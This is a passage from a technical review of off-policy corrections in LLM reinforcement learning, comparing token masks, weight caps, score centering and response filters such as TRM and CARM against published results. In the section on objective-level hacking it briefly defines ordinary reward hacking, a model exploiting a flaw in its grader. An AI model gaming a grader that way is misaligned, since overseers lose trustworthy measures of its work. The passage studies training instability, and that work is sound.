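The PPO clip beat both unregularised versions of centering on five of the six tasks, which is a poor result for a method meant to replace clipping. Some averages come from runs that differed widely, and the standard deviation for centering on WebShop was 36 points. On mathematics with a dense model and the same refresh interval, centering worked well, and the penalty changed average accuracy by less than a point. The interactive tasks used a different model, so the contrast can't be attributed to the task alone. But on mathematics with a mixture-of-experts model, centering alone also fell behind the version with truncation when the engine received new weights only every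 512 updates.

The least encouraging results come from a software engineering test with one run per setting. At the lower of two learning rates, the model trained with centering solved 58.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, and the model trained with truncation solved 52.3%. When the learning rate doubled, centering fell to 21.1% and centering with truncation to 36.0%, while truncation alone stayed at 51.5%. Adding the penalty to centering with truncation raised the score from 36.0% to 54.5% at the higher rate but reduced it from 59.1% to 54.8% at the lower rate.

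Han and Hu describe another limit of token-level corrections in general. Even an exact correction estimates how to improve on the rollout engine's policy. If mismatch has made that policy worse than the trainer's, an update can improve on the rollout engine's policy and still make the trainer's policy worse than it was.

### What each method stores and what bias remains

The mask and the cap need only one recorded probability per token, while the other methods also need part of the rollout distribution. The table lists what each method stores and shows the result of applying it to the rare token in the three-token example. The first result column gives the change in the rare token's logit under a constant reward, where the change should be zero. The second gives the change when the rare token always leads to a correct answer and the other tokens do so a quarter of the time.

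| Rule | Extra data per token | Constant reward | Rare token always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | None | 0 | +0.0147 |
| Weighted mask, 0.5 to 5 | None | −0.0196 | +0.00004 |
| Cap of 5 | None | −0.0049 | +0.0110 |
| Jackpot, weights capped at 5 | Top 20 | −0.0045 | +0.0110 |
| SIS | Top 10 | −0.0167 | +0.0022 |
| Score centering | Top 128 or extra draws | 0 | +0.0022 |
| Score centering, cap of 5 | Top 128 or extra draws | 0 | +0.0110 |

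Jackpot's bias is almost the same as an ordinary cap's, which is consistent with its lack of advantage when the mismatch is mild. For this token, SIS behaves like no correction. Score centering removes the false push but leaves the rare token's real contribution as small as its rollout probability. A cap restores three quarters of that contribution.

Centering is therefore the addition with the clearest purpose for a team that already truncates its importance weights, provided the rollout engine can return enough of its probability distribution and receives new model weights often. But all of these rules act on one token at a time, so they don't correct the small mismatches that accumulate over a whole response.

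## Rejecting whole responses instead of tokens

Every rule so far corrects the choice of the next token but not the earlier text, which the rollout engine also generated. For example, a token mask drops the oversampled token from *LongCat-Next* but keeps the perhaps 2,000 tokens after it, even though the trainer would have produced the text they continue only a fortieth as often. If the trainer and the rollout engine assign the same probability to each of those later tokens, no token-level rule masks or reweights them.

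Li and Liu compare weighting each token by its own ratio with the exact correction, which weights the whole response by the product of its token ratios. Separate token weights leave a bias that can grow with the square of the response length. The product has no bias, but its variance can grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\chi^2$ is the average squared token weight minus 1. With $\chi^2 = 0.001$, the average squared weight of a response is about 60 after 4,096 tokens and about 13 million after 16,384.

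In September 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed avoiding both problems by dropping every token of a response when the response as a whole shows too much disagreement.

### How the error grows with length

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive limits on the error that token-level weights leave. Let the reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be a policy's expected reward. For each position, take the change in expected reward if the trainer chose that one token and the rollout engine wrote the rest. Token-level weights estimate the sum of these changes, $L$. With $\pi$ for the trainer and $\mu$ for the rollout engine, the true difference is

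$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = L + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb E_{c\sim\pi}[g_t(c)] - \mathbb E_{c\sim\mu}[g_t(c)]\right)$$

where $c$ is the text before token $t$ and $g_t(c)$ is the gain from letting the trainer choose that token. The sum is the error. Both averages in it use the same gain, and they differ only in which engine wrote the earlier text.

Let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest total variation distance between the engines' next-token distributions after any text they could produce. The gain at one position is at most $2\varepsilon$. The two distributions over earlier texts are at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$ apart, because each earlier token adds at most $\varepsilon$. The averages of a quantity no larger than $2\varepsilon$ can then differ by at most $4\varepsilon \times (t-1)\varepsilon$, and adding up the positions gives

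$$|\text{error}| \le 2T(T-1)\,\varepsilon^2$$

Doubling the length of a response quadruples the limit, because there are twice as many positions and the texts before them have, on average, twice as many tokens in which to diverge.

The paper tightens this classical bound by using other measures of the divergence between earlier texts. The table shows the results for 4,096 tokens, assuming a KL divergence of at most $\delta = 0.0001$ at any position and a divergence of $D = 0.01$ over whole responses. The last row also assumes $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and a total variation distance of $V = 0.05$ over whole responses.

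| Bound | Formula | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-marginal | $\tfrac43 T^{3/2}\,\delta$ | 35.0 |
| Mixed, KL | $2T\sqrt{\delta D}$ | 8.2 |
| Mixed, total variation | $4T\varepsilon V$ | 4.1 |

The improvement is about four-hundredfold, but 4.1 is still four times the largest possible reward. A distance of 0.05 over whole responses already implies that the two expected rewards differ by at most 0.05, so an error limit of 4.1 adds nothing in this example. The Pinsker-marginal bound falls below 1 only for responses shorter than about 380 tokens. Li and colleagues call their guarantee non-vacuous, but the abstract of the version published at ICML, also titled *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, claims only that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

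The assumed $\delta$ is also optimistic. The bounds need a limit on the *maximum* divergence per token, and Ma and colleagues estimated the *average* at 0.0006 on a dense model and 0.0015 on a mixture-of-experts model.

### What the guarantee assumes

Trust Region Masking (TRM) keeps a response only if the KL divergence between the engines is at most $\delta$ at every position. The paper argues that a token mask cannot improve the bounds, which depend on the distance between the two policies. Setting a token's loss to zero changes the update but not that distance.

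The same is true of dropping a whole response, as the paper acknowledges in a remark. The bounds require the divergence to be small after every text the engines could produce, including texts they didn't sample. TRM rejects responses only when this condition fails, and then the bounds no longer apply. Rejecting only a small share of responses doesn't make the gap small either, because the rejected responses tend to have the largest importance weights.

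Li and colleagues therefore give the mask two more modest purposes. It removes responses that would add a lot of variance, and the share of responses it rejects serves as a test of the assumption. They recommend keeping at least 70% of responses, which they treat as a sign that the engines are close enough for the theory to be relevant.

They also prove a weaker result without the assumption:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L_{\text{masked}} - B - r - V$$

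$L_{\text{masked}}$ is the version of $L$ computed from the accepted responses, $B$ bounds the error on those responses, and $r$ is the share of responses rejected. When a filter rejects half of all responses, the predicted improvement must exceed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 before this inequality guarantees any improvement.

The training runs are better evidence for TRM than the bounds. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, vLLM and FSDP, PPO's clip made training less stable than plain token-level weights did. Rejecting whole responses stabilised it, with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest divergence in the response or 0.001 on the average. When these limits were doubled, neither stabilised training alone, but using both did, which suggests that isolated spikes and a general drift are both harmful. At a $\delta$ of 0.05, though, the 8.2 in the table becomes about 183, so the theory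 doesn't explain why these runs were stable. The comparison also doesn't include a token mask, and *Beyond Precision* warns that masking extreme samples at either level can still end in collapse in longer runs.

### Scores for a whole response

A response filter has to reduce thousands of ratios to one number. Let $z_t$ be the logarithm of either the mismatch ratio or the total ratio at token $t$. The limits below are those Li gives for verl, unless another source is named.

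The **product of ratios** score is $\exp(\sum_t z_t)$, the exact importance weight of the response. An example band is 0.5 to 2. verl calls this option a sum of K1 because K1 is the usual name for $-z_t$.

The **geometric mean** of the token ratios is $\exp(\frac1T\sum_t z_t)$, or the mean of K1 in verl's terms. The band is typically only 0.999 to 1.001 because most tokens have a ratio near 1.

In **K3**, each token contributes $e^{z_t} - 1 - z_t$, which is never negative. Over samples from the rollout engine, this averages exactly to the KL divergence between the engines. Typical limits on the mean over a response are 0.001 to 0.01. The same limit on the sum becomes stricter as responses get longer.

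With **K2**, each token contributes $\frac12 z_t^2$, which is almost the same as its K3 contribution when the disagreement is small. But the documented range for the mean of K2 is 2.0 to 2.5, at least 200 times the range for K3, so an engineer who copied those values would reject almost no responses.

**Single worst token.** TRM uses the largest KL divergence at any position, computed over the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues say this adds no overhead because the trainer computes its own logits anyway, but the system must also store the rollout engine's logits, which take as much space as score centering over the full vocabulary. When the rollout logits are unavailable, they recommend using the largest K2 among the sampled tokens.

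For a rare token, K2 can be far larger than the full divergence it replaces. The token from the earlier comparison of thresholds has a trainer probability of 0.01 and a rollout probability of 0.0014. If the engines otherwise agree, the full divergence at that position is about 0.006, far below the limit of 0.05. The token's K2 is 2.0, forty times the limit, so the whole response is rejected. A response passes a K2 limit of 0.05 only if all its ratios lie between about 0.73 and 1.37.

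The next table shows the scores for four invented responses. The last row gives the score used by CARM, a newer method that averages the absolute values of the logarithms.

| Score | 10 tokens, all ratios 1.1 | 100 tokens, all ratios 1.1 | 100 tokens, ratios alternate 10 and 0.1 | 100 tokens, one ratio 10, the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2.6 | 13,780 | 1 | 10 |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.023 |
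| Mean K3 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | 4.05 | 0.067 |
| Largest K2 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| CARM | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 1.023 |

### Long answers and short ones

The engines' probabilities differ by the same ratio on every token of the first two responses, but an upper limit of 5 on the product of these ratios keeps the short response and removes the long one. Li calls this the length trap. The model then learns mainly from short responses, even if the long ones are just as sound step by step.

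A steady ratio of 1.1 exaggerates the problem, and the product for a typical long response shrinks rather than grows. The ratio averages exactly 1 over rollout samples, so its logarithm averages slightly less than 0, by an amount equal to the KL divergence. At Ma and colleagues' KL divergence of 0.0006 per token, the average logarithm after 4,096 tokens corresponds to a product of about 0.09, and at 0.0015 to a product of about 0.002. With a band of 0.5 to 2, most long answers would fall below the lower bound. An upper bound alone would keep them, but if the trainer also uses the product as a weight, their weights would be close to zero.

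Judging a response by its worst token also penalises long responses. If each token fails independently with probability $p$, a response of $T$ tokens passes with probability $(1-p)^T$. To keep 70% of 4,096-token responses, no more than about one token in 11,500 can fail. For 16,384-token responses, the limit is about one in 46,000. IcePop's band, which is much looser than 0.73 to 1.37, rejects one or two tokens per thousand.

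Averages avoid this, but they have a milder bias against short responses, because the mean varies more over fewer tokens. If the errors are small and independent and the divergence is 0.0006 per token, the average log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.0035 over 100 tokens and 0.0005 over 4,096. A band of 0.999 to 1.001 would reject most of the short responses and keep most of the long ones. On a model with a divergence of 0.0015, the typical geometric mean is 0.9985, and the same band would reject most long responses too, so the limits have to be set for each pair of engines.

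Li and colleagues propose two averages to replace the worst-token rule. The simpler one is the mean of $|e^{z_t}-1|$, for which they recommend a limit between 0.03 and 0.10. They note that this mean slightly favours long responses. The other average gives less weight to tokens near the end, where little text remains for an error to affect.

### Ratios that cancel

The third response in the table has a geometric mean of exactly 1, the best possible score, although the engines differ tenfold on every token. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, built Cancellation-Aware Response Masking to catch such cases. It keeps a response if

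$$\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|z_t|\right) \le \tau$$

with $\tau$ between 1.02 and 1.04 in the experiments. At the same limit, CARM rejects every response that the geometric mean rejects, because an average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average.

The limit also restricts how many tokens can have extreme ratios. Choose any band of ratios, and let $b$ be the distance in logarithms from 1 to its nearer edge. Each token outside the band uses up at least $b$ of the total, which is at most $T\log\tau$, so the share of such tokens in an accepted response is at most

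$$\frac{\log\tau}{b + s}$$

where $s$ is the average distance by which these tokens overshoot the band. For PPO's band of 0.8 to 1.28, this is at most 8.9% of tokens with $\tau = 1.02$ and 17.6% with $\tau = 1.04$.

The bound is loose for the tokens that a mask like IcePop targets. With a band of 0.5 to 5 and $\tau = 1.02$, up to 2.9% of the tokens in an accepted response could lie outside the band, more than ten times IcePop's usual rejected share. A single token with a ratio of 1,000 adds 0.0008 to the average of an 8,600-token response, against a limit of about 0.02. CARM therefore measures how much the engines disagree overall, and isolated spikes barely affect it.

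Zhang and colleagues applied both filters to the same 1,024 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to see how often cancellation matters. They set the limits at 1.005 for the geometric mean and 1.02 for CARM.

| | CARM keeps | CARM rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean keeps | 160 | 195 |
| Geometric mean rejects | 1 | 668 |

More than half of the responses that passed the geometric-mean test failed CARM. In one of them, with 8,619 tokens, the average absolute logarithm was almost ten times the size of the signed average, and no token contributed more than 0.43% of the total, so the disagreement consisted of thousands of small differences in both directions.

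It is unclear whether a response should be rejected when its token ratios cancel. The signed sum of the log-ratios is the logarithm of the response's true importance weight, so such a response has a weight near 1, and the trainer would have generated it about as often as the rollout engine did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this weight is correct, but object that it doesn't limit the disagreement on individual tokens, whose gradients the trainer still computes one at a time.

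### CARM's results

The runs used GRPO with at least 16 updates per batch, and the filter acted on the total ratio, which the trainer recomputed at each update. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems or four programming benchmarks. CARM also outperformed both IcePop and training without a response mask.

| | Worst token (TRM) | Geometric mean | CARM |
|---|---|---|---|
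| Mathematics, 4B model | 54.80 | 61.59 | 63.45 |
| Mathematics, 9B model | 66.92 | 67.29 | 70.42 |
| Programming, 9B model | 61.52 | 65.28 | 68.31 |

The comparison with TRM is not quite fair because this version of TRM used the K2 substitute with a limit of 0.05, which is much harsher on rare tokens than the full divergence.

CARM's lead over the geometric mean is more convincing, but it partly reflects selection. Zhang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their scores on three years of AIME problems, which are three of the four mathematics tests, and the reported limits are also the ones with the best AIME scores. On the 9-billion-parameter model, AIME scores ranged from 69.7 to 74.0 over five limits for the geometric mean and from 73.0 to 77.5 over four limits for CARM. CARM's range is higher, but neighbouring limits often differ by as much as the two methods do. On BeyondAIME, the fourth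 test, which was not used to choose checkpoints, CARM led by 3.7 points on the smaller model and 2.1 on the larger one.

A badly chosen limit can hurt performance far more than a badly chosen rejection score. On the smaller model, loosening the limit on the geometric mean from 1.01 to 1.02 lowered the AIME score from 66.7 to 52.6.

Over training, the geometric mean filter rejected 55.7% of responses on the smaller model and 52.8% on the larger one, and CARM rejected 54.5% and 52.3%. The two filters rejected nearly equal shares on the larger model, but CARM's AIME score was 3.5 points higher, so it matters which responses a filter removes as well as how many. TRM rejected even more and scored lower. All of these shares are far above the 30% at which Li and colleagues would conclude that their theory doesn't apply.

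The experiments do not show whether the absolute value is the best remedy for cancellation. Terms also cannot cancel in the mean of K3, which is already available in verl, or in the mean of $|e^{z_t}-1|$. Comparing CARM with one of these would show whether its specific formula matters or any score without cancellation would do.

### Masking only the wrong answers

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes a response mask that depends on the advantage $A$:

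$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and } -\frac1T\sum_t z_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logarithm of the total ratio, and $\delta$ is a limit that the developers choose. The mask removes a response only if it scored below its group's average and the current model is less likely to write it than the rollout engine was. Liu and colleagues say DeepSeek adopted their geometric-mean filter, although that filter has two bounds and ignores the advantage. Swift offers DeepSeek's mask as an option, off by default.

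The developers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas bad answers it would no longer give can mislead or destabilise training. The rule also applies the logic of PPO's clip to whole responses instead of single tokens, since it blocks updates that would push the policy further from the data and keeps those that would bring it back.

The published evidence for the rule is thin. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says only that it improves stability in some otherwise unstable training scenarios. The same recipe also includes routing replay, which the paper calls crucial, and restricts the trainer to the tokens the sampler was allowed to choose. These two steps probably remove much of the numerical mismatch before the mask is applied.

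Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by applying CARM's filter only to responses with a negative advantage. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 60.28% on AIME, compared with 75.63% when the filter applied to all responses. On a programming benchmark, it scored 42.22%, compared with 50.58%.

This is weaker evidence against DeepSeek's rule than the size of the gap suggests. The run without any response mask reached 70.42% on AIME, so filtering only the wrong answers was ten points worse than filtering nothing. The 75.63% also differs from the 77.50% in the main results, which gives some idea of how much scores vary between runs. The test also kept CARM's tight limit and its two-sided score, so its filter removes wrong answers that have become more likely, which DeepSeek's condition would keep.

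An imbalance in the advantages may explain the damage. In the earlier group of eight responses, the two correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 each and the six wrong ones have −0.58 each, so the total is zero. If the filter can remove only wrong responses and removes three of them, the total becomes +1.73. Over many groups, this acts like a constant positive reward and brings back the mean-score bias. With a loose limit, the mask would rarely reject anything and would cause little of this imbalance, so DeepSeek's rule could still be harmless or useful.

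### Which responses disappear

Most response filters select for more than numerical accuracy. They most obviously select by length, but the model's uncertainty also matters. By Yu and colleagues' formula, a small disagreement in log-odds changes the logarithm of the ratio by about $1-p$ times as much, where $p$ is the token's probability. Suppose the engines typically differ by 0.1 in log-odds. A response whose tokens have an average probability of 0.9 then has an average absolute log-ratio of about 0.01, and CARM keeps it at $\tau = 1.02$. If the average probability is 0.7, the average absolute log-ratio is about 0.03, and CARM rejects the response. The engines disagree equally on both responses, but the filter removes the one generated with more uncertainty. Unfamiliar reasoning is most likely to appear in such responses.

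Filtering on the total ratio also removes responses the model has just learned from, which may be why filtering on the mismatch ratio worked better in Zhong and colleagues' runs.

Selection can also distort the comparison within a group. If the two correct answers in the group of eight are long and the filter removes both, the six wrong answers remain, each with an advantage of −0.58. Training then only pushes the model away from wrong answers on that problem, even though it solved the problem twice. Recomputing the advantages from the six remaining answers would make them all zero, so the problem would provide no training signal.

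How much data one bad token removes depends on how the response is scored. Suppose one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit and responses have 5,000 tokens. A token mask removes 0.01% of the data. A worst-token filter removes about 39% of the responses, or nearly 4,000 tokens for each token over the limit. With 16,000-token responses, it removes about 80%. Average scores are much less sensitive to single tokens, and filters that use them remove data mainly when the disagreement is spread through the response.

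Some of the discarded text was more useful than the rest. The tokens after a bad one continue a text that the trainer would seldom have produced, while the tokens before it follow ordinary text, and only their reward depends on what came later. This is a reason to use a rule that depends on position, such as CPPO, from *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. CPPO is stricter with early tokens, since a shift there affects everything that follows, and it gives each response a budget for the disagreement that builds up over the text so far. Because it still masks single tokens, a bad token near the end of a response doesn't make the trainer discard the thousands before it.

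## What happens in training runs that use the filter

Published training runs have had mixed results on whether a token mask is worth its bias. The IcePop mask did well in its inventors' first experiments, but the same group later saw the training and inference engines diverge while the mask was on. In one outside comparison, IcePop scored lower than training without a mask.

### IcePop's first results

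The main comparison in *Every Step Evolves* uses Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, 0.75 billion of them active per token. The Ling Team trained it on the same data in three ways: with IcePop and bounds of 0.5 and 5, with truncation at its recommended setting, and with plain GRPO. They tested each version on AIME 2025, sampling 64 answers per problem.

IcePop scored higher than truncation throughout training. The team reports that it improved the starting AIME score of 63% "by over 14%", which would make the final score about 77% if the figure is in percentage points and about 72% if it is relative. They report a final relative lead over truncation of 6%, which is about four points in either case. AIME has 30 problems, so four points is little more than one problem. Sampling 64 answers makes each score precise, but it doesn't show how much the score would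 change if the team repeated the training.

If the lead is real, very few tokens produced it, since IcePop rejected only one or two per thousand.

On Ring-1T, the team compared IcePop only with plain GRPO. Under GRPO, the gradients and the gap between the engines both grew rapidly. After the switch to IcePop, the gap was much smaller and training was stable. Smaller gradients are partly a direct result of dropping tokens, so the smaller gap is better evidence that IcePop works better than no correction. The team did not run truncation at this trillion-parameter scale, so the result doesn't show whether dropping tokens works better than capping their weights.

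Later users report similar benefits. *InftyThink+* describes training as substantially more stable after replacing GRPO with IcePop and leaving the sampling and advantages unchanged. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, IcePop scored 0.7 to 3.2 points higher than training without correction on all three mixture-of-experts models.

The Ling Team lists the numerical differences that persist between the engines, even with IcePop, as a limitation of Ring-1T and calls them "a latent source of instability".

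### Fewer rejections and a wider gap

In May 2026, Guo and colleagues described a run with that instability. As training went on, IcePop rejected fewer tokens, yet the average difference in log-probability between the engines kept growing. The probability the trainer assigned to newly generated tokens also gradually declined, and training became less stable and less effective.

They also found that the result was very sensitive to the bounds. The gap grew much faster with a band of 0.4 to 5, which they present as the effect of shrinking the accepted region. But this band is wider than IcePop's usual 0.5 to 5. Either they compared it with a band that had a lower bound below 0.4, or the change loosened the filter and their description is backwards.

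If the change narrowed the band, rejecting more tokens made the gap worse. If it widened the band from 0.5, accepting more tokens made the gap worse, even though it should have made the average gradient slightly more accurate. The only newly accepted tokens would have been those with ratios between 0.4 and 0.5, which the rollout engine samples 2 to 2.5 times as often as it should, and IcePop gives such tokens their exact weight. Until someone repeats the comparison, it is good evidence that the lower bound matters, but it doesn't reliably show which way to move it.

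### How the rejected share can fall while the engines diverge

The rejected share counts only tokens outside the band, while the average gap includes every token. Suppose 0.2% of tokens have a ratio of 10 at first and the log-probabilities of the rest differ by 0.01, so the average gap is about 0.015. If the share with a ratio of 10 later falls to 0.1% while the difference on the other tokens grows to 0.05, the average gap rises to about 0.052. The filter then rejects half as many tokens, although the average gap has more than tripled.

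A fixed band is especially likely to miss growing disagreement on high-probability tokens. For example, IcePop keeps a token with a probability of 0.9 in the rollout engine and 0.6 in the trainer, because its ratio is 0.67. If one token in twenty changed from perfect agreement to this state, the average gap would rise by about 0.02 with no extra rejections. This explanation also fits the decline in the trainer's probabilities. If it is right, KPop, the replacement that Guo and colleagues propose, would miss the same disagreement, because this token's divergence is only 0.31 and KPop's usual limit is 2.

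Guo and colleagues blame the uniform band, which rejects too many low-probability tokens. That could help explain why training goes wrong, but not why the share of rejected tokens falls. If the trainer's probabilities are declining, more tokens should be in the range where a modest disagreement pushes the ratio out of the band.

The mask may also train the model to avoid the tokens it rejects. When the advantage is positive, dropping a token lowers its logit, so the model would gradually produce fewer tokens that fail the test. The rejected share would then fall because the filter had changed the model, even though the two engines' probabilities matched no better than before. When the advantage is negative, dropping a token raises its logit, so the overall effect depends on which answers contain the rejected tokens.

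Guo and colleagues tested only the choice of band. None of these explanations has been tested directly, but logging the rejected tokens' probabilities and advantages would help a lot to tell them apart.

The rejected share can also rise. In the asynchronous experiment that introduced ENTR, IcePop's share rose from 0.07% to 19% as training became unstable. The probability ratios in that experiment included substantial policy drift, which can push both likely and rare tokens out of the band. A low rejected share can occur in a healthy run, a run with growing disagreement inside the band, or a run in which the model avoids the rejected tokens.

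### One bad token in a response

*LongCat-Next*, from the Chinese technology company Meituan, looks at individual tokens instead of averages. While Meituan was training the model to answer questions about images, the model's entropy exploded and its responses filled with garbled text. The gap between the engines grew at the same time, and the problem was worst in long responses.

Many of the collapsed responses were traced to the few oversampled tokens discussed earlier. The rollout engine could give such a token a probability above 0.4 when the trainer gave it only about 0.01. Once numerical error caused one to be sampled, the rest of the response had to continue from it. The number of responses with at least one token whose two probabilities differed by more than 0.4 rose along with entropy and gradient size, and the reward eventually fell.

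This order of events is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. A model whose output has begun to break down also produces unusual text, on which the engines may disagree more, so the bad tokens could be partly a result of the breakdown.

Truncation and a second correction, MIS, delayed the entropy explosion by only a few training steps. This is expected for truncation, because the bad token's weight of 0.025 is already far below any cap and the tokens after it keep their normal weights. A token mask would also train on the rest of the response. It is unclear whether the developers tested a mask, because they say MIS stands for "multiple importance sampling", while Yu and colleagues use the abbreviation for a mask on whole responses.

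Averaging over the response can also hide the bad token, which has a log-ratio of about −3.7. In a response of 8,000 tokens, it lowers the average log-ratio by less than 0.0005. If the other tokens have ratios of 1, the geometric mean stays inside even the narrow band of 0.999 to 1.001.

The developers instead keep a response only if it passes two tests:

$$\max_t\left|\mu(a_t)-\pi(a_t)\right| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H \le \bar H + n\,\sigma_H$$

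Here $\mu$ and $\pi$ are the rollout and trainer probabilities, $H$ is the entropy of the response, and $\bar H$ and $\sigma_H$ are its mean and standard deviation over the responses in the mini-batch. The developers choose the limits $\delta$ and $n$.

Like DPPO, the first test measures disagreement by the difference in probability, but it drops the whole response and ignores the sign of the advantage. Rare tokens don't trigger it, because the difference can exceed a limit of, say, 0.3 only if at least one engine gives the token a probability above 0.3.

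The entropy test fails more easily because its limit depends on the batch's mean entropy. It rejects garbled responses when there are only a few, but if most of the batch becomes garbled, the mean rises and the test rejects little. Even when no responses are garbled, it may remove the most uncertain ones, which are sometimes the most exploratory.

With both filters on, the reward rose steadily. In a related experiment with a model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model, reinforcement learning raised the score on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images, from 49.3 to 53.5. These gains are relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so they show that the whole recipe works but not how much either filter contributes.

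### Objective-level hacking

LongCat-Next's diagnosis explains how a numerical error can damage a response, but not why the errors become more common. The engines' code stays the same during training, so if the differences between their outputs grow, the weights must be changing in a way that makes those differences larger.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* that the training objective drives this movement. In what they call *objective-level hacking*, training follows a false signal because tokens receive the wrong weights, even if the grader is perfect. In ordinary reward hacking, by contrast, the model exploits a flaw in the grader.

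Their argument starts from the ordinary objective. Let $X_t$ be what token $t$ contributes to it, which is the advantage times the update ratio, with constants for averaging. If the trainer had sampled the text, the objective would be the average of $\sum_t X_t$ under the trainer's distribution $\pi$. Because the rollout engine samples it, each token in effect has an extra weight of $1/k_t$. That weight averages exactly 1 under $\pi$, so the objective changes by approximately

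$$\Delta J \approx \sum_t \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\left(X_t,\ \frac{1}{k_t}\right)$$

The model can increase this term in ways unrelated to solving the problem. If the advantage is positive, it can favour tokens that the rollout engine samples too often, and if the advantage is negative, it can avoid them.

Any rule that reweights tokens adds a similar term. If the rule multiplies token $t$ by $\phi_t$, the addition is

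$$\Delta J_{\phi} = \mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_t X_t(\phi_t-1)\right]$$

IcePop's weights correct the frequencies of the accepted tokens, so $\phi_t$ is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. The addition is then minus the contribution of the rejected tokens. This is the same missing term found in the earlier calculation of the mask's bias. Dong and colleagues further claim that such a bias makes the engines disagree more.

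The filter was tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which was trained on mathematics problems using vLLM and Megatron, with four updates per batch. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the mismatch ratio over all tokens in a training step.

Truncating the importance weights made the disagreement grow much more slowly. Truncation doesn't change either engine's arithmetic, so it must have worked by changing what the model learned. The disagreement still grew, so Dong and colleagues examined PPO's clip as another possible source. They varied its upper limit and compared the results with GSPO, which clips whole responses.

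| Clipping rule | Share clipped at step 4 | Share clipped at step 400 | Growth of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, upper limit 1.28 | 0.15% | 0.13% | Slowest of the three |
| Token, upper limit 1.24 | 0.19% | 0.28% | Faster |
| Token, upper limit 1.20 | 0.24% | 0.35% | Fastest |
| Whole response (GSPO) | 15.3% | 8.5% | No abnormal growth |

A tighter token clip made the disagreement grow faster, although it removed only two or three tokens per thousand. GSPO removed far more tokens without causing this growth, so the effect cannot depend only on how much data a rule discards. But GSPO also changes the ratio in the objective, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of token clipping.

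The best experiment started from the stable GSPO run and changed only the weights of the tokens.

| Change to the weights | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Tokens below 0.1 trainer probability count 1.2, 2 or 3 times | Grew, faster with larger weights |
| Tokens below 0.1 trainer probability count zero times | Grew |
| Every token gets a random weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 | No abnormal growth |

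Systematically increasing the weights of low-probability tokens by 20% was enough to make the mismatch between the engines start growing, while random changes of about the same size were not. This is strong evidence that biased token weights can cause the engines to diverge and that added variance of this size does not. These runs are also the closest thing to a test of the suspicion that a token mask can increase the mismatch it is meant to control, because one of them gave rare tokens zero weight, which is a crude form of masking.

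The proposed mechanism is less certain than the effect. Doubling a token's weight and removing the token add terms of opposite sign to the objective. If the model diverged because one of these terms rewarded disagreement, the other should have discouraged it, yet both runs diverged. Any persistent push in the wrong direction may move the weights away from the region where the engines agree well. Dong and colleagues similarly attribute the growth to the distortion itself rather than its direction.

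None of these runs used IcePop, so applying their results to it requires further extrapolation. IcePop rejects a few tokens per thousand, mostly for large disagreements, whereas the zero-weight run removed every token below a probability of 0.1. The clipping experiment suggests that a few tokens per thousand can matter. In the truncation run, however, the cap corrected more bias than it introduced, even though a cap also reduces the weight of rare tokens.

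Once the disagreement between the rollout engine and the trainer starts to grow, it can reinforce itself. The rollout engine tends to sample rare tokens whose probability it overestimates, so a larger disagreement pushes the average ratio of these tokens further below 1. That distorts their weights in the objective, which increases the disagreement again. Dong and colleagues use this loop to explain why going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data often fails to prevent a collapse.

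Ma and colleagues trace the instability of mixture-of-experts models mainly to inconsistent routing. The two accounts are compatible, since routing differences could produce most of the initial disagreement while biased weights determine whether it grows. Rounding in the final softmax is too small to do either. When Dong and colleagues simulated that step in BF16, the ratios stayed between 0.98 and 1.02. Repeating their weighting experiment with routing replay would show whether the disagreement can grow without routing differences.

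### When IcePop did worse than no mask

The least favourable results for IcePop come from Zhang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for CARM, their whole-response filter. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on mathematics and also trained the larger one on programming. The run without a mask still used PPO's clip.

| Average over four benchmarks | No mask | IcePop |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B model | 43.69 | 36.91 |
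| Mathematics, 9B model | 64.13 | 57.90 |
| Programming, 9B model | 58.44 | 65.43 |

IcePop scored lower on every mathematics benchmark for both models, by 1 to 14 points, and higher on every programming benchmark, by 5 to 11 points.

The comparison used only the Ring-1T bounds of 0.5 and 5 for IcePop, but four limits for CARM and five for the geometric-mean filter. On the smaller model, the geometric-mean filter's AIME average ranged from 52.4% to 69.2% depending on the limit, so IcePop's result at a single untuned setting is weak evidence of how well it could have done.

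It is also unclear which ratio the mask used. Zhang and colleagues define only the total ratio, the *current* trainer probability divided by the rollout probability, and no separate one for IcePop. The original IcePop applies the mask to the mismatch ratio. The difference matters here because each batch supplied at least 16 updates, during which the total ratio could drift.

If the mask did use the total ratio, it would have removed tokens because the model had changed. PPO's clip keeps the gradients of some of those tokens so that training can reverse an unwanted shift.

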